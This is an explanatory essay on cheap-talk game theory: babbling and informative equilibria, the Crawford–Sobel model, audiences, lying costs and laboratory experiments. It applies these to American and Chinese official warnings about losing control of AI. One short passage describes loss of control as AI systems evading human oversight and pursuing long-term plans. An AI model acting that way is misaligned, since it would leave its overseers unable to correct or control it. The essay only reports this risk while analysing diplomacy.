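# Cheap talk between rivals: when costless statements change behaviour, and what American and Chinese statements on AI loss of control convey

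## What cheap talk is and the games used to study it

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, that the hearer cannot verify and that does not bind the speaker. A seller's praise of a used car is usually cheap talk, and so is a government's declaration of peaceful intent. Since the 1980s economists have built formal models of cheap talk, and they and political scientists have applied the models to hiring, bargaining, legislation and war. People listen to cheap talk and often benefit from doing so, even though a liar can use the same words as easily as an honest speaker, which seems to give a sceptical hearer no reason to listen.

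The United States and China are rivals, and both have recently talked about the danger of losing control of artificial intelligence (AI). Whether such statements can change what the other side does depends on the game the two are playing and on what each knows about the other.

### What makes talk cheap

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described these messages as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". Each adjective removes one ordinary reason for believing somebody.

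Because the message is costless, it is not a costly signal, meaning an act whose cost is worth bearing for one kind of speaker but not for another. For example, a firm whose washing machines rarely break can offer a free-repair warranty at little expense, but a firm that makes bad machines would lose money on the same offer, so buyers can infer quality from it. Because the hearer cannot verify the message, it is not a disclosure of evidence either. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the field, gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she plays at least this well, though not that she plays no better, since she may be playing badly on purpose. And because the message is nonbinding, it is not a commitment. A tenant who signs a year's lease owes the rent even if she changes her mind in March, but she would not if she had only told the landlord that she expected to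 stay.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, attribute scorn for talk to a misunderstanding of the word "cheap", which describes sending the message rather than its consequences. Words do not directly change anyone's payoff, but the hearer's response does, and a misinformed hearer may do something that hurts the speaker too. Even a speaker with no scruples about lying can therefore do better by being honest.

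### Why a hearer can always ignore it

Farrell and Rabin show this with a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Game theorists call this private information her type. Rayco knows only that the two types are equally likely, and it must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Each cell below gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
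|---|---|---|
| **Sally's ability is high** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sally's ability is low** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose Sally can send one of two messages, "my ability is high" or "my ability is low". What Rayco should conclude from "high" depends on how often each type of Sally would say it. If the able Sally always says it and the less able Sally never does, the probability of high ability rises from 1/2 to 1. If the less able Sally also says it half the time, the probability rises only to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. If both types always say it, the probability stays at 1/2. These results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. Under this rule, a message is informative only if the types differ in how often they send it, whatever its words literally mean.

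An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, given its beliefs. Honesty is an equilibrium here because, if Rayco believes Sally and assigns the job accordingly, lying would get her the job she likes less. Game theorists call this an informative equilibrium because the messages change the hearer's beliefs.

The game also has an equilibrium in which Rayco ignores whatever Sally says. With even odds on her type, Rayco gets 1.5 on average from giving her the undemanding job and 0.5 from giving her the demanding one, so it always gives her the undemanding job. Sally's words then have no effect on her job, so she loses nothing by saying "high" whatever the truth. If both types say "high", Rayco is right to ignore the word. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information about the speaker and the hearer disregards them.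 Both sides do worse on average than under honesty (Sally gets 0.5 instead of 1.5, and Rayco 1.5 instead of 2), but neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

This construction does not depend on the particular numbers. Sobel points out that babbling remains possible even when speaker and hearer have identical interests. Game theorists can therefore show that talk can matter in a given situation by finding an informative equilibrium, but they cannot prove from the players' rationality alone that it must matter.

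Farrell and Rabin find the babbling outcome absurd in Sally's case. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, and here the answer gives them no reason for suspicion. This is a sensible claim about people, but it isn't a theorem. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, notes that ruling out babbling requires further assumptions, such as a cost of lying.

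Changing one payoff makes talk fail more seriously. Suppose the demanding job pays better and is hard to supervise, so that the less able Sally also prefers it, getting 2 there and 1 in the undemanding job. Rayco's preferences stay the same. Both types of Sally would now say whatever won the demanding job, so Rayco would learn nothing about her type from hearing it and would have no reason to believe her, even if they shared a language. Sobel gives the general condition that talk can convey something only if different types of speaker rank the hearer's possible actions differently. In many intermediate cases, the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information can get through in such cases.

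### Revealing facts and coordinating plans

Sally's statement is about a fact that she knows and Rayco does not. People also often talk to settle what each of them will do. Two colleagues who want to dine together in a town with three equally good restaurants may have no secrets from each other, but they still need to pick one of several equilibria, and saying "I'm going to the second" is enough. Talk helps less when the parties disagree about which equilibrium is best. Farrell studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that announcements help to sort out who enters but cannot coordinate the firms completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

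The same statement can serve both purposes. Dean imagines villagers who each decide whether to join a hunt, which succeeds only if everyone joins. Success is worth 1 to each villager, and joining has a cost that only he knows. Suppose there are two villagers, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.1. A villager whose cost is above 1 will never hunt, so each can expect the other to join at most 91 per cent of the time. Anyone whose cost is above 0.91 should therefore stay at home too. That lowers the chance of the other joining to at most 83 per cent, which rules out more villagers, and repeating the reasoning leaves nobody willing to hunt at any cost above zero.

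Now suppose each villager first says "yes" or "no". In one equilibrium, each says "yes" exactly when his cost is at most 1, and both hunt if both have said "yes". The hunt then takes place about 83 per cent of the time, whereas without talk it never did. From the other's "yes", each villager learns something about the other's cost and also when it is safe to hunt. Talk works here because a villager who stays at home gains nothing when his neighbour hunts in vain, so he has no reason to say a false "yes". Military rivals usually can gain from a false assurance.

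### What talk can change in three games

*The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, first published in 1960, offers a starting point for thinking about rivals. It distinguishes games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, from games of pure common interest, in which the players win or lose together (Schelling, 1980). The premium is "on secrecy" in pure conflict and "on revelation" in pure common interest. Wars, strikes and negotiations mix conflict with common interest, and Schelling called them mixed-motive games.

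His example of pure conflict is Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. Holmes wins if they choose differently and Moriarty wins if they choose alike. With 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and Holmes's payoff first, the game of opposed interests is:

| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
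| **Holmes stays on** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In equilibrium each man in effect tosses a coin. If some message from Holmes made Moriarty more likely to get off, Holmes would send it whenever he meant to stay on, so Moriarty would do better to ignore it. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) states the general result that when interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium with talk gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. If Holmes and Moriarty both won by meeting, they could arrange it with a single telephone call.

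The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, since both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Costless promises do not help there either, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin present it as a joint project in which Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work (Susan's payoff is listed first).

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
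|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Low effort earns Susan one point more than high effort, whether Roberto works hard (8 against 7) or not (6 against 5). She may promise high effort, and Roberto may even believe her, but low effort is still the best choice for both of them. Talk works by changing beliefs, and in this game neither player's best choice depends on what they believe the other will do. But Farrell and Rabin observe that, for moderate stakes, experimental subjects often behave as if they wanted to cooperate provided the other did, which means they are actually playing a different game.

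That different game is the stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if it will not. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can catch rabbits alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
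| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Friendliness on both sides is an equilibrium, and so is aggression on both sides. If both players are aggressive, each would gain 30 if they switched to friendliness together, but a player who switched alone would fall from 20 to 0. If player 1 thinks player 2 will be friendly with probability p, friendliness is worth 50p and aggression is worth 40p + 20(1 − p), so friendliness is the better choice when p is above 2/3. A statement that raises p from 1/2 to 3/4 therefore changes player 1's best action without changing any payoff. Whether a statement should raise p is disputed, because even an aggressive player wants the other to be friendly, which gives the aggressive player 40 instead of 20.

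### Rivals who do not know which game they are in

The three tables assume that everyone knows the payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, drop that assumption and use one table to cover several kinds of conflict. Each side chooses to be a hawk (by arming, say) or a dove. A side's hostility, h, is what it gains or loses by being a hawk, apart from anything the rival does. Facing a hawk costs c to a side that is a hawk itself and d to a side that is a dove. The payoffs to one side are then:

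| | Rival is a hawk | Rival is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | h − c | h |
| **Dove** | −d | 0 |

If q is the probability that the rival is a hawk, the net gain from being a hawk is h + (d − c)q. When d is larger than c, being caught unarmed is worse than a clash between two hawks, so a more hawkish rival makes a side want to be more hawkish too. Actions are then strategic complements, as in the stag hunt. When c is larger than d, the clash is worse and a more hawkish rival makes a side want to back down, which makes actions strategic substitutes, as in the game of chicken. Sending soldiers into a disputed territory can fit this second case if the land is worth taking unopposed but not worth a war.

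Suppose d is 4 and c is 1, so the net gain is h + 3q. A side with h = −1 will be a dove if it thinks q is below 1/3 and a hawk if it thinks q is higher, so news about the rival's intentions can tip it either way. A side with h = 1 will be a hawk at every q, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and a side with h = −4 will be a dove at every q. Only players with h between −3 and 0 can respond to what they hear. But h is private, so a government listening to its rival does not know whether the speaker is in that range or is a determined hawk who would also like to face a dove.

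### Warnings about losing control of AI

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 links it to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Citing the same report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, writes that regaining control could be very costly or impossible.

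Leaders now discuss the subject with each other in public. At the White House in September 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while President Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). During that visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. By 19 November the two leaders disagreed again, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

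It is unclear whether a government can learn anything from a rival's official warnings about losing control of AI. Such a warning is easy to issue and obliges nobody to slow down, and a foreign government can't verify that the speaker believes it. A government that fears losing control of its own systems has reason to issue one, but so does a government that has no such fear and wants its competitor to hold back.

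## How partly shared interests let a biased speaker reveal something true

Suppose one government has tested a new method of training AI systems and knows how dangerous it is, while a rival government is about to use the method without knowing. The first government wants the rival's precautions to match the danger, since an accident could hurt both countries. It also wants them to go somewhat further, because caution slows a competitor down. The rival knows this, so it shouldn't take a warning at face value. But it shouldn't ignore the warning altogether, since both sides agree that a more dangerous method calls for more care.

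Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in every equilibrium, a biased speaker in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth. If the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, the hearer does better the closer their preferences are. The theorem covers a broad class of preferences, but one special case gives exact numbers.

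### A speaker who wants a little more

Let the danger of the training method be a number θ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (extremely dangerous). The speaker knows θ, and the hearer knows only that every value is equally likely. After receiving the speaker's message, the hearer chooses a level of precaution, a. The hearer's payoff is −(a − θ)², so it does best by matching its precautions to the danger. The speaker's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², which is highest when a equals θ + b. Both sides know b, the speaker's bias, which is the gap between the level of precaution the speaker wants and the level the hearer would choose if it knew θ.

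Suppose the speaker's bias is 0.05 and the hearer believes any figure it receives. If the true danger is 0.40, the speaker wants precautions of 0.45, so it reports 0.45. A hearer who understood this would subtract 0.05 from every report. The speaker would then report 0.50, and the hearer would learn to subtract 0.10. The adjustments never end, because the speaker always gains by adding 0.05 more than the hearer subtracts.

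Rough statements can be credible because they rule out small exaggerations. If the only messages are "low" and "high", a speaker who knows that the danger is low can't raise the hearer's estimate by just 0.05. Saying "high" would raise it so much that the hearer would take far more precaution than the speaker wants. Wolitzky points out that a speaker with a small bias can also be exactly honest when the truth can take only a few widely spaced values, since even the smallest lie would move the hearer too far.

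### Where the cut-offs fall

Suppose the speaker has N messages, one for each range of danger, and call the cut-offs between the ranges θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The hearer answers each message with the midpoint of its range, which is the average danger there. At a cut-off the speaker must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If it strictly preferred one of them, it would also prefer that message when the danger was very slightly different, and the cut-off would lie somewhere else. The speaker's ideal action at the cut-off, θₙ + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

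θₙ + b = ½ [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives:

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is thus 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, the widths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w has to be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the speaker can use at most three. The lowest range has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the next two have widths of 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. The speaking government might call the danger "slight" below 0.13, "serious" between 0.13 and 0.47, and "grave" above that. Its rival would respond with precautions of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. When the danger is exactly 0.13, the speaker wants precautions of 0.18, halfway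 between 0.07 and 0.30, so it gains nothing by choosing the stronger word.

Without talk, the hearer would set its precautions at 0.5, and its average squared error would be 1/12. The last column below shows what share of this error the most informative equilibrium removes.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
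| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0% |

Even an equilibrium with two distinct messages requires the bias b to be below 0.25. At b = 0.25 the lower range shrinks to nothing, and babbling is the only equilibrium. So a speaker who wants precautions a quarter of the scale above what the facts justify can convey nothing, even though it agrees with the hearer that more danger calls for more care.

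The ranges also differ in width. A speaker known to want more caution is most precise when it reports little danger, since that report runs against its bias, while "grave" covers more than half the scale. If a government instead wanted to play the danger down, perhaps to keep outsiders away from its own laboratories, its admissions of grave danger would be the precise ones.

The speaker's own temptation to exaggerate hurts it. Its expected loss is always the hearer's expected loss plus b², so before it learns the facts it too would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. Equilibria with fewer messages also exist, and Wolitzky describes a test for choosing among the equilibria, which Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel proposed in 2008. The test rejects any equilibrium in which a speaker who knows that the danger is zero would want to prove it. With b = 0.05, that speaker wants precautions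 of 0.05, but the hearer would choose 0 if it had proof. The hearer chooses 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two messages. Both are further from 0.05 than 0 is, so the speaker would want to prove that the danger is zero. With three messages the hearer chooses 0.07, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so only the three-message equilibrium passes.

All this depends on the speaker wanting a fixed amount more than the facts warrant. If a government wanted its rival to stop work no matter how safe the method was, its reports on this single question would carry no information, like the claims of the job applicants who all want the same job.

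### Speaking to two audiences at once

A government's public warning to a rival also reaches domestic firms, voters and allies, who may act on it in ways the government doesn't want. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two states of the world is true and addresses two listeners, each choosing between two actions.

Their model fits a government that wants its rival to hold back and its own firms to press on, whatever the truth about the method. Each illustrative number below is the government's gain when an audience acts on the truth instead of the opposite belief.

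| | Method is dangerous | Method is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival acts on the truth** | 3 | −1 |
| **Domestic firms act on the truth** | −1 | 3 |
| **Both do** | 2 | 2 |

The government would always call the method dangerous if it spoke only to its rival, and safe if it spoke only to its firms, so neither audience would learn anything. When it makes one public statement to both, honesty gives it 2 in either state and a lie gives it 0, so both audiences can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

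A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Suppose the government gains 2 if the rival acts on the truth, whether the method is safe or dangerous, so it would be honest in a private meeting. But it loses 3 if its firms learn that the method is dangerous. Admitting the danger publicly would leave it 1 worse off, so it would call the method safe in public whatever the truth, and the rival would learn nothing from a statement it could have believed in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and give treaty negotiations and summits as possible cases. They suggest that making every negotiating statement public might produce "only vacuous posturing". They also prove that a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will be honest with both together, though the reverse does not hold.

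People in a laboratory respond to a second audience much as the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) reports an experiment in which 48 Princeton students played versions of the game with one hearer and with two. It compares two-hearer games with the one-hearer games that composed them, making ten comparisons in all. In all ten, adding the second hearer made speakers more or less truthful, as predicted. Hearers adjusted correctly in eight. They seemed to pay too much attention to their own relationship with the speaker and too little to the other hearer, but this error faded with practice.

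### Several issues and several speakers

A speaker who cannot credibly say how good something is may still be able to make a credible comparison. Wolitzky illustrates a result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh with a seller who has two goods and wants to sell either one. The buyer will take at most one, and the value of each good is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, as is the value of buying nothing. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both goods. But the seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. The comparison raises both the recommended good's expected value and the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

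A government that always wants its rival to be more careful could likewise say credibly which of two training methods is more dangerous, even if nobody would believe its account of how dangerous either one is. This works only while it doesn't mind which method the rival gives up. If its own laboratories relied on one of them, it would have a reason to condemn the other. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, recommendations of this kind persuaded people, but hearers partly discounted a recommendation when they knew the speaker was biased towards it. Wolitzky questions more fundamentally whether such equilibria are robust, since they rely on a speaker who is exactly indifferent between messages and still chooses the true one.

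Consulting several speakers can also help. Suppose a government needs to know both how dangerous a method is and how easily inspectors could detect its use. One adviser exaggerates the danger but has no stake in detection, and another is biased about detection but not about the danger. The government can ask each one about the question on which they are impartial. Wolitzky recounts that Marco Battaglini generalised this idea in 2002, showing that a hearer could learn everything from any two speakers whose biases point in different directions.

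Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi found a weakness in this scheme in 2008. The two quantities may limit each other, so that a very dangerous method can't also be very easy to detect. The first adviser then has a reason to understate how easy detection is, because the hearer can then believe the danger is greater. If there is only one quantity, the hearer can still try to keep two speakers honest by responding in a way that is bad for both whenever they disagree. This fails if the speakers are strongly biased and sometimes make honest mistakes.

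### Repeated talk and shared work

The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model talks only once, whereas governments negotiate over many rounds and the talks may collapse at any point. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that this risk of collapse can lead the speaker to reveal more. With b = 0.1, the hearer can learn from a single message at most whether the danger is above or below 0.30. In one of their examples, which Wolitzky works through, the speaker first says whether the danger is above 0.20. If it is, the talks continue with probability 5/9, and the speaker then says whether it is above 0.40. The first statement stays honest because a speaker who exaggerates when the danger is near 0.20 may find that the talks end there, leaving the hearer believing in a much greater danger than the speaker intended. The gain is small, with the hearer's average squared error falling from 37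 to 36 per cent of what it would be without talk.

If the same two parties deal with each other indefinitely and the truth eventually comes out, the hearer can threaten never to listen again after a lie, which in principle makes complete honesty possible. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) argue in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that carrying out the threat would hurt both sides, so the two parties would probably agree to start afresh. They prove that if the parties can renegotiate like this, the hearer can't get close to its best possible outcome. The hearer has to give the speaker some of what the speaker wants, for example by taking somewhat more precaution than the facts justify. On this account, a government that wanted frank warnings from a rival year after year would have to let the rival benefit from giving them.

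The speaker may also act after speaking. Venkatesh (2017), in *Cheap Talk with Strategic Substitutability*, considers two parties contributing to a joint project, where the more one does, the less the other needs to do. In his main example the speaker's bias is 0.4, which would rule out any communication in Crawford and Sobel's case. But if the speaker can make up whatever it thinks the hearer has left undone, it has no need to exaggerate and can report exactly how much work is required. If its resources are limited, it is truthful only when little work is required, and if they are very limited, it conveys nothing.

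Joint funding of research on a common danger might fit this description, but a race to build more capable systems would not, because each side's effort threatens the other instead of contributing to a common task.

### When lying costs a little

Purely cheap talk is an extreme case. Officials who give a false account of a safety test may have to invent data and keep colleagues quiet, and they risk exposure later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds such costs to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost grows with the size of the lie, and a number k sets how heavily it weighs. When k is zero, the model is the same as Crawford and Sobel's.

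Once k is positive, almost every speaker exaggerates, but the hearer can still learn a good deal. Speakers with low values to report exaggerate by different amounts, so the hearer can work backwards from each claim to the truth. Speakers with high values cannot claim more than the top of the scale, so they cluster on the strongest messages. The hearer therefore learns little from the most alarming statements except that the danger is high. As k rises from zero, fewer speakers cluster at the top and the exaggeration fades.

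The exaggeration does not mislead hearers on average, but speakers cannot safely drop it, because a hearer who expects inflated claims would discount a plain one and conclude that the danger was lower than it is. This could explain why officials keep using language that everyone discounts. Kartik gives the example of stockbrokers' analysts, who issue inflated recommendations for companies that their firms do business with.

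### What people do in the laboratory

Outside a laboratory, researchers can seldom tell what a speaker knew or how far the speaker's preferences differed from the hearer's. Cai and Wang controlled both in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; final version 2006). Their subjects were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 92 took part in the three main sessions. In each round a computer paired the subjects and showed the speaker a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The speaker sent a message about it, and the hearer then chose an action from 1 to 9. Hearers earned most by matching the secret number, and speakers earned most when the action exceeded it by a known bias, d. No two subjects met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

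The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium for each bias. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Bias d | What the speaker can reveal in theory | Secret number and message: predicted, observed | Message and action: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 |
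| 1.2 | Whether it is at most 3 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 |

As the theory's main prediction says, a larger bias made messages less informative and hearers less trusting. But except at the smallest bias, where theory allows complete honesty, speakers revealed more and hearers believed more than theory predicts. Experimenters call this over-communication.

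The extra communication was most striking at d = 4, where theory predicts only babbling. Speakers sent "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, as one would expect of people who want a high action, but the rest of the time many of them gave something away. The secret number averaged 2.9 when the message was "1" and 6.0 when it was "9". Hearers could have profited from this, but they trusted the messages too much. They answered "9" with an average action of 6.6 and earned 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The extra communication at this bias therefore hurt hearers and helped the speakers who were trying to mislead them, with speakers earning 36.9 points against a predicted 29.5.

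Cai and Wang found no sign that experience reduced over-communication. One group played 31 rounds at d = 4 without moving towards the equilibrium. The result also held when the experimenters replaced the speaker's information with a random number one time in ten, which suggests that hearers weren't simply deferring to an expert. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese subjects. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments support the predicted effect of bias but give little or no support to the ranges in Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. Speakers tend instead to add something to the true number.

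Two possible reasons are that people dislike lying and that they misjudge their opponents. Cai and Wang could sort about three-quarters of their subjects into types by how many steps ahead they thought. Some speakers told the truth and some hearers believed what they were told, while players who thought further ahead added or subtracted the bias.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, test the two explanations against each other. They had subjects play in teams of two, whose members exchanged opinions on how to play, and inferred from these opinions what each subject believed about the other side. Most speakers who told the truth were choosing the best reply to what they expected hearers to do, though their expectations often differed from equilibrium. Subjects' honesty in a separate task with no opponent was a poor predictor of their honesty in the game. The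 paper also cites an experiment by Matthias Sutter in which many speakers told the truth in order to deceive, because they expected the hearer not to believe them. Over-communication therefore seems to come more from mistaken beliefs about opponents than from reluctance to lie.

### Whether governments would over-communicate

If that explanation is right, we would expect governments to over-communicate less than students do. Governments employ people to study a rival's motives, have dealt with the same rivals for decades, and have far more to lose from misplaced trust. In the experiment that looks most like their situation, Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two speakers with private preferences competed to influence one hearer. The speakers over-communicated at first, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

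There is still reason to expect some surplus honesty from governments, because their false statements are harder to sustain than a student's. Many people inside a ministry or a laboratory know the truth, and some of them may talk. This is Kartik's cost of lying, and it doesn't depend on anyone being naive. Its size will vary with the country and the secret.

Evidence from real diplomacy is thin. In *The result of world powers in WTO*, Yun Wang (2013) applied the distinction between public and private talk to China's dealings with the United States and the European Union after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. For the first five years, China addressed both in public under a review procedure. From 2006 it also held a separate dialogue with Washington, which reportedly improved relations. This is consistent with a second audience having hindered the earlier talks, but relations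 could have improved for many other reasons.

The findings about bias and audiences are probably the safer ones to apply to states. They follow from the theory, they appeared repeatedly in experiments, and they require only that speakers respond to their incentives. But the experimenters displayed the speaker's bias on the hearer's screen, whereas a government has to guess it, and guessing too low or too high can mislead it. A hearer who believes that b is 0.05 answers "grave" with precautions of 0.73. If b were really 0.6, the speaker would say "grave" every time, and the hearer would be taking precautions of 0.73 against a danger that averaged 0.5. If the hearer instead thought b was 0.6 when it was really 0.05, it would ignore warnings that could have removed four-fifths of its error.

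## When stated intentions help two sides coordinate

A government can usefully tell its rival what it plans to do, even if it knows nothing else that the rival doesn't. In a stag hunt, both sides prefer joint restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. A statement such as "we will hold back" might create that expectation.

In Myerson's version of the game, a side becomes friendly if its estimate of the chance that its rival will be friendly rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If announcements raised both sides' estimates in this way, both would be friendly and each would be right about the other. But an aggressive rival could make the same announcement just as easily, so it is hard to explain why either side should raise its estimate on hearing it.

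### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin consider what a sensible hearer would ask about a statement. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and Susan tells him which restaurant she is going to. Roberto can ask whether she would still want to go there if she thought he believed her. She would, because she would expect to find him there. Her statement is self-committing, meaning the speaker wants to carry it out if the hearer believes it. Farrell argued in 1988 that such a statement deserves belief.

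Roberto can also work out that Susan wouldn't want him to believe her if she were really going somewhere else, because she would end up eating alone. Her statement is therefore also self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the hearer to believe it only if she intends to carry it out.

A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. The speaker does better by defecting even if the hearer believes her, and she wants the hearer to cooperate whatever she plans to do. In the stag hunt, a promise to cooperate passes one test and fails the other.

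| Statement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the second restaurant" | Yes | Yes |
| "I will hunt stag" | Yes | No |
| "I will cooperate" in a prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

Suppose one of two competing firms proposes that both cut their output to keep prices high, and each would return to full production if the other cheated. If the firms care enough about future profits, each wants to keep to the arrangement as long as the other does, so the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that planned to cheat would make the same proposal, since it would profit from even one period of its rival's restraint. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from discussing prices, and there would be little reason for this if such talk had no effect. Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the law.

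### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a self-committing promise was not enough. He used a stag hunt between two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin later named Artemis and Calliope. The payoffs are shown below, with Artemis's first.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
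| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Someone who hunts rabbits gets 7 if the other hunter does too, and 8 if the other hunts stag and leaves her all the rabbits. If p is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 9p on average and hunting rabbits is worth 8p + 7(1 − p). Stag is therefore the better choice only when p is above 7/8.

Suppose Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits. She gains 1 if Calliope hunts stag, so she promises to hunt stag. If she has instead decided to hunt stag, she needs Calliope's help and makes the same promise. Calliope would hear the same words in both cases, so by Bayes' rule they should not change her belief. Unless she was already about 88 per cent sure that Artemis would hunt stag, she should hunt rabbits.

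Aumann's argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who with Reinhard Selten had developed an influential method for choosing among equilibria. Their method gave priority to an equilibrium with higher payoffs for everyone. In 1995, Harsanyi wrote that he would drop this criterion and consider only which equilibrium was less risky.

Aumann's reasoning is most convincing if Artemis makes up her mind before she speaks. Farrell replied that the case is less clear if she speaks first and decides afterwards. Suppose she has promised to hunt stag, and thinks Calliope will believe her and hunt stag with probability r, and will otherwise hunt rabbits. Keeping the promise is worth 9r and breaking it is worth 7 + r, so she keeps it if r is above 7/8. Calliope can do the same calculation, so she should hunt stag if she is confident that Artemis expects to be believed, and rabbits if she isn't. Either attitude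 justifies itself, and Charness (2000) observes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that Farrell's and Aumann's views are both internally consistent, and that the choice between them depends on what people actually believe about each other.

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, give a reason why trust might prevail. They suppose that people reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing. A one-step thinker expects to face a naive player who picks an action at random and announces it honestly. When she speaks, she assumes her words will have no effect, so she chooses rabbits, which yield 7.5 on average against 4.5 for stag, and says so. When she listens, she believes the speaker. A two-step thinker expects to face a one-step thinker, who will believe her. She therefore promises to hunt stag and does so, because 9 is better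 than the 8 she would get by deceiving her partner. People who think further ahead do the same, so the hunt succeeds whenever both hunters think at least two steps ahead.

This answers Aumann only if people slightly prefer to be honest. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that talk would otherwise have no effect in their model. The preference can be tiny, because it only has to affect what people say when they are otherwise indifferent. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where communication leaves average payoffs unchanged.

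### When the hearer does not know the speaker's costs

The dispute between Farrell and Aumann is hard to settle when everyone knows the payoffs, because the speaker then has no private information to reveal. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, studied a speaker who has some. In their example, two firms each decide whether to invest in a new technology. Investment brings a firm 100 if both invest and nothing if it invests alone. Each firm also receives a small amount x, which can be positive or negative, whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself.

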